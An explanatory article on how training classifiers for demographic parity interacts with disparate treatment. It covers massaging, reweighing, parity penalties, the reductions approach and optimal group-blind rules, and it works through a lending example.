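# Demographic parity and disparate treatment: how training a model for equal group outcomes changes the treatment of individuals

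## Equal outcomes, equal treatment and how they conflict

Demographic parity is a fairness standard that requires an automated system to approve, hire or admit the same share of each group, for instance of men and of women. Anti-discrimination law in the United States and many other countries prohibits giving anyone a worse decision because of race or sex. These two requirements can conflict when the groups differ on whatever the system predicts. Since about 2008, computer scientists have proposed training methods meant to satisfy both at once. Whether those methods succeed depends partly on what "treatment" means.

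### Scores, cut-offs and selection rates

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "reject" for loan applications. Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first turns what the lender knows about an applicant (the features, written x) into a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The classifier then compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. The model learns to score from past cases, each with a recorded outcome (the label, written y). An unconstrained model is trained only to predict these labels accurately.

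A protected attribute, written z, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. The groups it defines are called protected groups. A group-blind model does not take z as an input when it is used to make decisions.

Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and an accurate model places them in three bands.

| Repayment probability | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision at a cut-off of 0.5 |
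|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 | approve |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | approve |
| 0.45 | 30 | 50 | reject |

A lender who wants as many correct decisions as possible approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means a cut-off of 0.5. The lender then approves 70 people in A and 50 in B. Of the 120 approved, the lender can expect 84 to repay (48 from the top band and 36 from the middle one). Of the 80 rejected, 44 would have defaulted. So 128 of the 200 decisions should be correct, an expected accuracy of 64%.

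A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, here 70% for A and 50% for B. Demographic parity requires the rates to be equal:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = B)

where ŷ = 1 stands for the favourable decision. The same condition goes by other names, among them statistical parity and equal acceptance rate, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes. That paper also proves it equivalent to a condition on the pool of successful people, whose make-up must mirror that of the applicants. In the lending example A supplies half of the applicants but 58% of the approvals.

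Exact equality is hard to achieve, so researchers usually measure the distance from it. One measure is the difference in selection rates, here 20 percentage points. Another is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, here 50/70, or about 71%. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has supported a rule of thumb that this ratio should be at least 80%, which the lender would not meet.

The formula does not include the true outcome y. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) points out that one can therefore check or enforce demographic parity on data without labels. For the same reason, parity takes no account of whether the decisions are correct. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, regard that as a strength where the labels come from past human judgments that may have been prejudiced, as in recruiting and lending. Where reliable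 outcomes exist, they think the criterion can mislead, because some of the gap between groups may reflect real differences in qualification. Much of the later dispute is about which of these situations applies to a given dataset.

### Two legal doctrines and their technical namesakes

In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. A worker who alleges it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has to show that the employer discriminated intentionally, according to UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025). Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms a protected group without justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, and the theory later spread to housing and credit, according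 to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. That executive order, signed in April 2025, aims to end the theory's use as far as possible. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that drops it for lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

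Computer scientists borrowed both terms and narrowed them. For Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, a classifier is free of disparate treatment if

P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x)

so that, once the features are known, learning the person's group changes nothing about the decision. It is free of disparate impact if it satisfies demographic parity. A toy case from Zafar and colleagues' 2017 paper shows how the two can come apart. Three men and three women walk past police, who look for a bulge in the clothing and for closeness to a crime scene. One classifier ignores sex and stops all three men but only two of the women, so the rates differ. Another stops two of each. But of a man and a woman who both have a bulge in their clothing and are both near the crime scene, it stops only the man.

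The technical definitions of disparate treatment and disparate impact differ from the legal ones. To keep readers from confusing them, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, called the technical versions "treatment parity" and "impact parity". A failure of demographic parity is at most the start of a legal case for disparate impact, because an employer or lender with unequal selection rates may still be able to justify them as a business necessity.

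The mismatch on the treatment side matters more here. The legal doctrine covers both explicit use of a protected attribute and intentional discrimination through a proxy, which is another input that helps predict that attribute. Literacy tests for voters are the standard example of a proxy. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their 2019 paper, where they mention redlining (refusing services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there), but they address only explicit disparate treatment. This is a reasonable way to keep the problem tractable, but it leaves out the part of the doctrine that would be hardest to reconcile with their method.

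Lipton and colleagues consider a case in which some function g recovers a person's group z from their other features x, so that z = g(x). Anyone can then rewrite a rule f(x, z), which openly uses the group, as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking z as an input. They argue that the rewritten rule should be no less suspect in law than the original. They concede that perfect recovery is unlikely in practice, though partial recovery is common. They also describe the legal status of openly using a protected attribute to even out results as debated.

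### Similar decisions for similar people

The intuition behind the ban on disparate treatment is that people who are alike in the relevant respects should fare alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this into mathematics under the name of individual fairness. Their classifier M may use chance, so it gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). They assume a measure d(x, y) of how different two people x and y are for the task at hand, and require for every pair

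D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two distributions. With only two outcomes and their simplest choice of D, this says that if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1. Applicants at distance zero must have identical chances. A rule that gives everyone the same odds always passes, so the framework then looks for the rule that costs the decision-maker least among those that satisfy the condition.

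The approach depends on the measure d, which somebody has to choose. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They wrote that one of the most challenging parts of their framework was justifying the assumption that such a measure is available. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs experts to score only a small sample of pairs, but its guarantee is weaker. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) object that the approach replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair measure. They add that so many traits vary with race or sex that almost any measure may allow some discrimination.

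The obvious criterion for treating two loan applicants as alike, that they have the same probability of repaying, is not neutral because it depends on the lender's records. If those records understate how well members of B repay, an applicant from B in the 0.45 band may really resemble one from A in the 0.6 band. A systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one a fair process would have recorded is called label bias. In discussing affirmative action, Dwork and colleagues similarly suggest that a measure may miss potential that stayed undeveloped because of unequal access to resources, and that one could then adjust the distances between groups.

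They were clear, however, that demographic parity could not replace individual fairness, because a firm can satisfy parity and still pick the wrong people. It might invite enough minority candidates to interviews to equalize selection rates and pass an audit, but take little care to invite the strongest. It could then cite their poor results as a reason not to invite minority candidates in future.

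### Why equal rates break the order of scores

Suppose for now that the repayment probabilities are correct and that the lender treats everyone in a band alike, whatever their group. Let a, m and c be the chances of approval in the top, middle and bottom bands. The expected number of approvals is 40a + 30m + 30c in group A and 20a + 30m + 50c in group B. The middle-band terms cancel, so the difference is 20(a − c).

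That is zero only if a = c. So a lender who ignores group membership can equalise the rates only by approving people with a 45% chance of repaying as often as people with an 80% chance. The lender could do this by approving everybody, approving nobody or holding a lottery, but not by using any useful cut-off.

The alternative is to use group membership to decide between applicants in the same band. If the lender keeps A's 70 approvals, it must approve 20 more people in B, all from the 0.45 band, while still rejecting all 30 people in A's 0.45 band. If it keeps B's 50 approvals, 20 people in A must lose theirs. Even if all 20 come from A's 0.6 band, every applicant in B with the same score keeps the loan. With finer bands, lowering the cut-off for B or raising it for A would mean rejecting some people in A who score higher than people approved in B. The lender could also mix the two approaches.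 The mixtures differ in how many good decisions they lose, but all of them approve or reject somebody out of score order.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, in general, the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce between two groups equals the Earthmover distance between them, provided that the distance d between any two people never exceeds 1. The Earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. If applicants in the same band are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1, turning A into B means moving 20 people in 100 from the top band to the bottom. The Earthmover distance is therefore 0.2, and the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 already produces the maximum gap of 20 percentage points.

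Groups that look alike under the measure therefore get similar selection rates without any special effort, and the conflict arises only when the groups differ. For that case, Dwork and colleagues proposed requiring parity, keeping the similarity condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. They openly described this as preferential treatment. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* and still describe the two ideals as often mathematically incompatible.

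### The promise of using the attribute only in training

Setting separate cut-offs for A and B, known as group-specific thresholds, would produce equal rates directly. But the lender would need to know each applicant's group when making a decision. It may not have that information for privacy reasons, or disparate treatment law may bar it from using it. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that avoids this problem by using the protected attribute only during training.

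A classifier of the kind they studied draws a boundary through the space of features and approves everyone on one side. Write d_θ(x) for an applicant's signed distance from the boundary, which depends on the model's parameters θ. Code the two groups as z = 0 and z = 1, and let z̄ be the average of z. Ordinary training picks the θ that minimises a loss L(θ), a measure of error on past cases. Zafar and colleagues added a constraint:

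minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d_θ(xᵢ) ≤ c

The sum runs over the N past cases, and c is now a small tolerance that the designer sets. The quantity in the middle is the covariance between group and distance from the boundary, which grows when members of one group tend to be further on the approved side. Constraining the selection rates directly would have made the optimisation very hard, so the constraint applies to the covariance instead, although zero covariance does not guarantee equal rates.

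After training, only θ remains, and a new decision requires only x. Zafar and colleagues concluded that withholding z dealt with disparate treatment and that the constraint dealt with disparate impact. They credited five of the seven earlier methods in their comparison with doing both. Some of these methods changed the training data, and others changed the learning procedure. A parity-trained model is a model produced by any such process, whether it uses a constraint, a penalty or a change to the data.

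In the lending example, a group-blind model that uses only an applicant's band must satisfy a = c, however it is trained. To do better, it needs a proxy, meaning another feature that helps to tell A from B within a band. Real data usually contain one. Dwork and colleagues warned in 2011 that months or years of online activity could reveal a person's membership of a group even after the field recording it has been deleted, and cited a study that predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends.

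Critics such as Lipton and colleagues therefore object that training for demographic parity works much like changing the labels or cut-offs by group, except that the model uses proxies in place of the withheld attribute. On this view, people who are alike in every respect relevant to the decision get different results depending on how closely they resemble one group or the other, even though the finished model doesn't take group membership as an input.

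## How a parity constraint changes labels and weights in training

One early method of parity training explicitly changes labels by group. For later methods, showing that training changes labels this way takes some algebra, and the result holds only under certain conditions.

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications. Of these, 123 describe methods that alter the training data, 212 describe methods that alter the training process, and 56 describe methods that adjust a finished model, with some publications counted more than once. Massaging and reweighing alter the data, while the parity penalty and the reductions approach alter the training process.

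### Massaging

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011), Kamiran and Calders describe a technique called massaging, which they first proposed in 2009. In their example, a company hired four of the five men and two of the five women who applied, a gap of 40 percentage points.

Massaging starts by training an ordinary model on these records to estimate each applicant's probability of being hired. It then ranks the rejected women from highest to lowest probability and the hired men from lowest to highest. It changes the first woman's label to "hired" and the first man's to "rejected", and continues down both lists in pairs until women and men have the same hiring rate in the records. The final model trains on the altered records.

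Each swap raises the women's rate by 1/n_B and lowers the men's by 1/n_A, where n_A is the number of men and n_B the number of women. With n applicants in all, the number of swaps needed is

M = gap × n_A × n_B / n

which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The table shows the swap, along with the weights that reweighing, a related method, gives to the same people.

| Applicant | Score | Recorded label | Label after massaging | Weight under reweighing |
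|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 98% | hired | hired | 0.75 |
| Man | 98% | hired | hired | 0.75 |
| Man | 89% | hired | hired | 0.75 |
| Man | 69% | hired | **rejected** | 0.75 |
| Man | 30% | rejected | rejected | 2 |
| Woman | 93% | hired | hired | 1.5 |
| Woman | 76% | hired | hired | 1.5 |
| Woman | 40% | rejected | **hired** | 0.67 |
| Woman | 2% | rejected | rejected | 0.67 |
| Woman | 2% | rejected | rejected | 0.67 |

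The new labels are positive for a woman with a score of 40% and negative for a man with a score of 69%. Kamiran and Calders relabel people near the borderline because this should reduce accuracy the least. They swap labels in pairs to keep the total number of positive labels fixed, which suits a bank with a limited number of loans to give.

Massaging changes training labels, and which labels it changes depends openly on group. The finished model does not need to know anyone's sex. Kamiran and Calders thought it contradictory to use the attribute in decisions that were supposed not to depend on it, and they worried about legal liability for "reverse discrimination". Yet in the same paper they treat classifiers with a separate cut-off for each group as the ideal, and write that methods without the attribute should come as close to it as possible. They therefore already saw massaging as a substitute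 for group-specific thresholds.

Equal labels do not guarantee equal decisions, though. In the lending example, an expected 63.5 of the 100 applicants in group A repay, against 56.5 in group B. The labels differ by only 7 points, while the approval rates differ by 20. The formula gives M = 3.5, rounded up to 4, so massaging relabels the four highest-scoring defaulters in B as repayers and the four lowest-scoring repayers in A as defaulters. Those four in B are all in the top band, where everyone already gets a loan, and those four in A are all in the bottom band, where nobody does. After the changes, the repayment rate in every band stays on the same side of 0.5 for both groups, so the retrained model approves the same 70 people in A and 50 in B. Massaging finds borderline cases only if the first model separates the recorded labels well, as it does for the ten job applicants.

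Massaging is still a standard technique. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, includes it in a catalogue of techniques and suggests using it to relabel borderline cases in old hiring records.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders considered massaging rather intrusive, and offered reweighing as an alternative that leaves every label alone. It gives each training example a weight that depends on its group and its label:

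W = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each record's weight is the frequency its combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the combination's actual frequency. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so hired women would make up 30% of the records if sex and hiring were unrelated. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. After weighting, each sex has three hirings and two rejections.

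Weighting changes no labels, but it can have the same effect as changing them. A model that minimises weighted errors should hire someone with probability p of being a positive case when p times the weight of a positive exceeds (1 − p) times the weight of a negative. For women this means 1.5p > 0.67(1 − p), or p above about 0.31, while for men p must be above about 0.73. If we take the scores in the table as the probabilities, the model would hire the woman at 40% and reject the man at 69%, the same two people whose labels massaging changed.

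That calculation assumes a model that can tell men from women. A group-blind model can use only what the other features reveal about sex. If sex makes no difference to the chance of a positive label once those features are known, the best cut-off for a given set of features lies between 0.31 and 0.73, depending on the share of people with those features who are women. If half of them are, it is about 0.54. Reweighing is therefore equivalent to a cut-off that varies with how much a person resembles one group or the other, which critics of parity training object to.

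For learning programs that do not accept weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed drawing a new sample in which under-represented combinations appear more often. A variant called preferential sampling duplicates and deletes borderline cases first. They tested preferential sampling on US census records of 48,842 people, with sex as the protected attribute and the task of predicting who earned more than $50,000. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the seven most similar past cases, had a gap of 17.93 points between men and women. After preferential sampling, the gap fell to 0.11 points, although the classifier did not receive anyone's sex at prediction time.

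A model can still pick up information about sex without the sex column, because one of the remaining columns records family relationship, with values that include "husband" and "wife". This helps explain why deleting the sex column alone did not reduce the gap between men and women. A decision tree trained on the unaltered census records had a gap of 16.48 points with the column and 16.65 without it.

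Orange Data Mining's *Reweighing* describes a component that adds these weights to a dataset, so Orange users can apply the method without programming.

### The parity penalty

Instead of editing the data, a designer can add a penalty for unequal results to the quantity that training minimises. Selection rates jump whenever a score crosses the cut-off, so the penalty needs a smoother stand-in. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, study a common one, the squared gap in average scores:

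R = (p̄_A − p̄_B)²

p̄_A and p̄_B are the average scores in groups A and B. Individual i's score is pᵢ = σ(fᵢ), where fᵢ is the model's raw output and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises L + λR, where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty R.

Write G for the gap p̄_A − p̄_B. Differentiating λR with respect to one person's raw output gives

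+2λG pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n_A for a member of A

−2λG pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n_B for a member of B

Training moves each output in the direction opposite to its gradient, so while A's average is higher, the penalty pushes A's scores down and B's up. The push is strongest for people with scores near 0.5, the usual cut-off, because the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest there.

The connection with labels appears when we add the gradient of the usual logistic loss, (pᵢ − yᵢ)/n, which pulls each score towards its label yᵢ. For a member of A the sum is (pᵢ − ỹᵢ)/n, where

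ỹᵢ = yᵢ − 2λG(n/n_A) pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For a member of B, the minus sign becomes a plus and n_B replaces n_A. So at each step, the penalty has the same effect as replacing the label y with ỹ.

In the lending example, the average score is 0.635 for group A and 0.565 for group B, so G = 0.07. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a score of 0.6 and both repaid their loans. Ordinary training would pull both scores towards 1. With the penalty at λ = 5, the target is about 0.66 for the applicant from A and about 1.34 for the applicant from B.

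The parity constraint is equivalent to relabelling, but nobody edits the records. The implied targets can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They also change during training, because the adjustment shrinks as the gap between groups closes, so one could not write down a single relabelled dataset before training begins.

A group-blind model must give the same score to everyone with the same features, so the penalty's pushes on those people's scores add up. The total is proportional to the share of A with those features minus the share of B with them. In the lending example, the top band holds 40% of A and 20% of B, so the penalty pushes down the scores of everyone in it, including members of B. It pushes up the scores of everyone in the bottom band and has no net effect on the middle band, which holds 30% of each group. If the data contain a proxy for group membership, the penalty acts on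 that too. Members of B whose features are more common in A have their scores pushed down along with members of A who share those features.

The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues works on the same principle. The covariance is proportional to the gap between the groups' average distances from the decision boundary (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*). For logistic regression, the equivalence with relabelling is exact. When the constraint is active, the solution also minimises the ordinary loss plus a term μ(zᵢ − z̄)fᵢ for each person, where μ is a fixed number. Because the label enters the logistic loss only through −yᵢfᵢ, adding this term is the same as training on the label yᵢ − μ(zᵢ − z̄). If the two groups are of equal size and μ is positive, this lowers every label in one group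 by μ/2 and raises every label in the other by the same amount.

Like the covariance, the gap in average scores can be a poor measure of the gap in selection rates. In the lending example, it is only about a third of the gap in approvals. Khatti and colleagues (2025) recommend steeper functions that bring nearly all scores close to 0 or 1, so that average scores and selection rates almost coincide. They also prefer a hard limit on the gap to a penalty, because finding a suitable λ requires retraining the model many times.

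### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to impose parity on almost any learning algorithm without changing its internal workings. The method reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones, in which each training example has a penalty for approval and a penalty for rejection.

Without a fairness constraint, a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. To add demographic parity, they attach a multiplier to each group's deviation from the overall selection rate r and minimise

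error + λ_A(r_A − r) + λ_B(r_B − r)

where r_A and r_B are the groups' selection rates. The multipliers λ_A and λ_B can be positive or negative. Approving one more person in A raises r_A by 1/n_A and r by 1/n. Multiplying through by n, we find that each approval in A carries an extra cost of

δ_A = λ_A/π_A − λ_A − λ_B

where π_A = n_A/n is A's share of the data. The formula for B has the same form, and the two extra costs always satisfy π_A δ_A + π_B δ_B = 0. With groups of equal size, an extra cost of δ for approving members of A thus comes with a discount of δ for approving members of B.

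A standard algorithm needs labels and weights, not pairs of costs, so Agarwal and colleagues make the lower-cost decision the new label and the difference between the costs the weight. For two equal groups, the results are as follows.

| Training example | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | New label and weight, δ = 0.3 | New label and weight, δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | δ | 1 | approve, 0.7 | **reject**, 0.2 |
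| A, defaulted | 1 + δ | 0 | reject, 1.3 | reject, 2.2 |
| B, repaid | −δ | 1 | approve, 1.3 | approve, 2.2 |
| B, defaulted | 1 − δ | 0 | reject, 0.7 | **approve**, 0.2 |

At δ = 0.3, no labels change and only the weights depend on group. For a model that can tell A from B, this is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. Once δ passes 1, labels flip. At 1.2, every example from A is labelled "reject" and every example from B "approve", so the algorithm is now trained to predict group membership, and the recorded repayment outcomes affect only the weights.

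Small multipliers only reweight the training examples, and the effect of reweighting depends on the model. Weights matter only where the model has to make mistakes. A model flexible enough to reproduce every training label makes none, so a shift of 0.3 would not change its decisions on the training data. To bring that model to parity on those data, the shift has to reach 1, the point at which labels begin to flip.

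To find the multipliers, the method trains a model, increases the multiplier on whichever group's rate is too far off, retrains, and repeats. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained models at random for each decision. Two applicants with identical features can therefore get different results by chance, which the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists as a drawback. With only two groups, a simpler version called grid search trains one model for each of a range of δ values, and the designer chooses among them.

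Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions approach with massaging and reweighing on census, criminal-justice and law-school data. Massaging often did worse than other methods on both accuracy and parity. Reweighing narrowed the gap in selection rates efficiently for the accuracy it lost, but the remaining gap was often substantial. A footnote in the paper suggests this is because reweighing produces weights that grid search could also produce when aiming for equalized odds, which compares selection rates only among people with the same recorded outcome, rather than demographic parity. The reductions approach matched or beat the alternatives on most of the tests. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let every method use the protected attribute at decision time, so the results do not show how well a group-blind version would have done.

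Fairlearn, the open-source toolkit that grew out of this work, literally relabels the data. Its developers write that the multipliers "cause the reweighting and relabelling of the input data". The user guide, Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, describes a signed weight for each example, whose sign corresponds to the label and whose size corresponds to the weight.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *OmniFair*, also convert a parity constraint into example weights that depend on a multiplier. They add that copying examples has the same effect when an algorithm does not accept weights. For instance, two examples with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 become two copies of the first and three of the second.

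The reductions approach is in current use. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* lists 8 June 2026 as the date of the toolkit's version 0.14.0. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standardised descriptions of fairness methods, describes the grid search version in another toolkit, AIF360. AIF360 users set a bound on the allowed violation, but the gap between two groups can be up to twice that bound, because one group's rate may be above the overall rate and the other's below it.

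### From training examples to new applicants

All these changes affect past cases. A new applicant has no label to change, so calling a parity-trained model's decision about them "relabelled" is an analogy. Lohaus and colleagues make the same distinction. They say the parity penalty and massaging explicitly treat members of different groups differently during training, and rely on that difference carrying over to people the model has not seen.

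How much of the relabelling carries over to the model's decisions depends on how well the features predict group. If they almost fully reveal it, as a column with "husband" and "wife" does for married people, a flexible model can come close to applying a separate cut-off to each group. If they reveal little, the changed labels act as noise, and the model either misses parity or reaches it by distorting everyone's scores. So although relabelling makes the training signal depend on group, one has to examine a finished model's decisions to establish whether it treats similar people differently.

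Lohaus and colleagues suggest that the methods may also change the same people's results. A penalised model should distort the scores nearest the boundary most and leave the others largely alone. Massaging pushes the cases nearest the boundary across it, and group-specific cut-offs move the boundary past them. Lohaus and colleagues write that, in hindsight, it is "not unreasonable" that all three methods relabel the cases about which an unconstrained model would be least confident. They offer this to explain why, in their experiments on image networks, penalised models made much the same decisions as a model that openly shifted its scores by predicted sex.

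The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the penalty's gradient fits this suggestion. So does the example of the ten job applicants, in which massaging and reweighing single out the same man and woman. The lending example does not fit, because massaging picks confident predictions that turned out wrong. Agreement is therefore most likely where outcomes are easy to predict from the features. Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets. They do not expect it to hold for fair representation learning, which tries to remove all trace of group membership from a model's internal features before the model makes a decision.

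Relabelling does not necessarily make the records worse. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods partly for cases like that of an employment bureau whose past placements had favoured white men for senior posts. A changed label may then be closer to what a fair process would have recorded, although massaging selects people by group and score, without evidence that those particular applicants were misjudged. They also intended the methods for accurate records. A bank might find that ethnicity helps to predict whether an applicant's relatives would step in to pay the mortgage, and Kamiran and Calders considered it unacceptable to use ethnicity this way even if it improved the forecasts.

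## What the most accurate classifier with equal selection rates does

The training methods described so far all try to equalise selection rates while losing as little accuracy as possible. A short derivation gives the form of the classifier that does this perfectly. Real training may fall short of this classifier, but better data and better optimisation would push a parity-trained model towards it.

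### When the lender knows the group

Suppose first that the lender may use group membership openly. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, given their features and group, and let h be the chance that a rule approves them. Approval is correct with probability p and rejection with probability 1 − p, so approving someone instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. The accuracy of a rule is therefore

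E[(2p − 1)h] + constant

where E is the average over all applicants and the constant is the accuracy of rejecting everybody. The lender wants to maximise this while keeping the selection rates r_A and r_B equal.

The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that puts a price on breaking the constraint. Instead of accuracy alone, one maximises

E[(2p − 1)h] − λ(r_A − r_B)

Members of A make up a share π_A of all applicants and members of B a share π_B, so the expression splits into a separate term for each person:

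h × (2p − 1 − λ/π_A) for a member of A

h × (2p − 1 + λ/π_B) for a member of B

Each term is largest if h is 1 when the bracket is positive and 0 when it is negative. The best rule therefore approves

members of A with p > 1/2 + λ/(2π_A)

members of B with p > 1/2 − λ/(2π_B)

These are group-specific thresholds. Raising λ makes the cut-off stricter for A and more lenient for B, which narrows the gap in selection rates until they are equal. At that point, no rule with equal rates can be more accurate. The λ term is zero for every rule with equal rates, so a more accurate one would score higher on the combined expression, which the threshold rule already maximises.

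Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. They argued, without using a multiplier, that a rule satisfying parity detains the same proportion of each group, and that the best such rule detains the riskiest people in each. Lipton and colleagues extended the result to partial parity, where the gap or ratio in selection rates only has to stay within a limit. Menon and Williamson independently reached similar conclusions in 2018. According to Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, neither Corbett-Davies and colleagues nor Menon and Williamson gave the thresholds explicitly. Zeng and colleagues derive them from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about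 the most powerful statistical test for a fixed rate of false alarms.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated the effects of equalising detention rates, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a risk model that did not use race and considered detaining the 30% of defendants it rated riskiest. Applying a single threshold to everyone would mean detaining 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. With thresholds chosen to equalise those rates, 17% of the people detained would be low-risk, meaning that they would be released under the single threshold. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%.

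The rule's probability cut-offs differ between groups, but *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) shows that they fall at the same rank within each group, so the rule approves the same top percentage of each. One can compute the decision for an applicant by finding their rank within their own group, averaging the probabilities at that rank in each group, weighted by group size, and approving them if the average is at least 0.5.

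In the lending example, suppose the lender breaks ties within a band at random. Between the 30th and 50th percentiles, members of A have a probability of 0.6 and members of B have 0.45. The average is 0.525, so both are approved. Below the 30th percentile, everyone has 0.45 and is rejected. The rule therefore approves 70% of each group, and within each group nobody is approved ahead of someone with a higher probability.

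### When the group is hidden

A group-blind model has to give the same chance of approval to everyone with the same features x. The two brackets in the derivation then merge into a weighted average, with weights equal to the probabilities that a person with features x belongs to A or to B. The best rule approves when

p(x) > 1/2 + (λ/2) × [P(A | x)/π_A − P(B | x)/π_B]

where p(x) is the probability of repayment given the features alone. If a person's features are more typical of A, the term in square brackets is positive and the cut-off rises above a half. If they are more typical of B, it falls below. If they reveal nothing about group, the cut-off stays at a half.

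Gaucher and colleagues proved that the optimal group-blind classifier has this form. They write that it "tries to guess the value of the sensitive attribute" to set the threshold. The classifier uses the probability of each group, and they point out that putting only the likeliest group into the formula for known groups would not, in general, produce parity. When the features determine group, the probabilities become 0 and 1 and the formula reduces to the two thresholds used when group is known.

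Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) deliberately build such a classifier in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*. They start from the decisions of an unconstrained model and choose which to reverse. Each person gets a "bias score", which is the bracketed term above (with a sign that depends on the original decision) divided by the model's confidence in that decision. Reversing the decisions with the highest scores closes the gap in selection rates with the smallest loss of accuracy. In practice, they train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the protected attribute, then combine the two. The resulting system doesn't need anyone's recorded group when it makes decisions, but it contains an explicit predictor of group. A single parity-trained model that reached the same optimum would make the same decisions without an explicit group predictor.

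*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) gives the corresponding result for scores, such as the interest rate or predicted income a lender assigns to each applicant. It covers two groups and requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both. The best group-blind score then depends on a person's features only through the ordinary prediction and a measure Δ(x) proportional to the bracketed term. People whose features are neutral between the groups keep their ordinary prediction. Other people's scores move to a common distribution, and each change is penalized by its square divided by the size of Δ(x). A change of a given size is therefore penalized least for people whose features reveal most about their group.

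Divol and Gaucher conclude that the score relies on an estimate of the unobserved attribute, "thereby indirectly implementing disparate treatment". Under the technical definition of Zafar and colleagues, it does not, because two people with identical features always get the same result. The optimal rule provably depends on estimated group membership. Whether that amounts to disparate treatment depends on whether people are owed the same decision when they are alike in the features that bear on repayment, or only when they are alike in every recorded feature.

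### The lending example solved three ways

Closing the gap in the lending example means either approving some people with a 0.45 probability of repaying, which lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1 per person, or rejecting some with a 0.6 probability, which lowers it by 0.2 per person.

When the lender knows each applicant's group, the most accurate way to equalise approval rates is to approve 20 of the 50 people in B's bottom band and nobody in A's. The expected number of correct decisions falls by 2 out of 200, which lowers accuracy from 64% to 63%. The multiplier is 0.05, which puts the cut-off at 0.55 for A and exactly 0.45 for B. Since all 50 people in B's bottom band are exactly at the cut-off, the lender has to choose 20 of them by lottery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this complication by assuming that probabilities vary continuously. Zeng and colleagues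 treat the general case and find that the best rule needs carefully chosen randomisation.

A model that receives only the band, without the group or a proxy for it, has to treat the top and bottom bands alike to keep selection rates equal. Approving both bands produces 28 more expected correct decisions than rejecting both, because the top band adds 36 and the bottom band loses 8. Approving the middle band adds another 12. The most accurate rule is therefore to approve everyone, with an accuracy of 60%.

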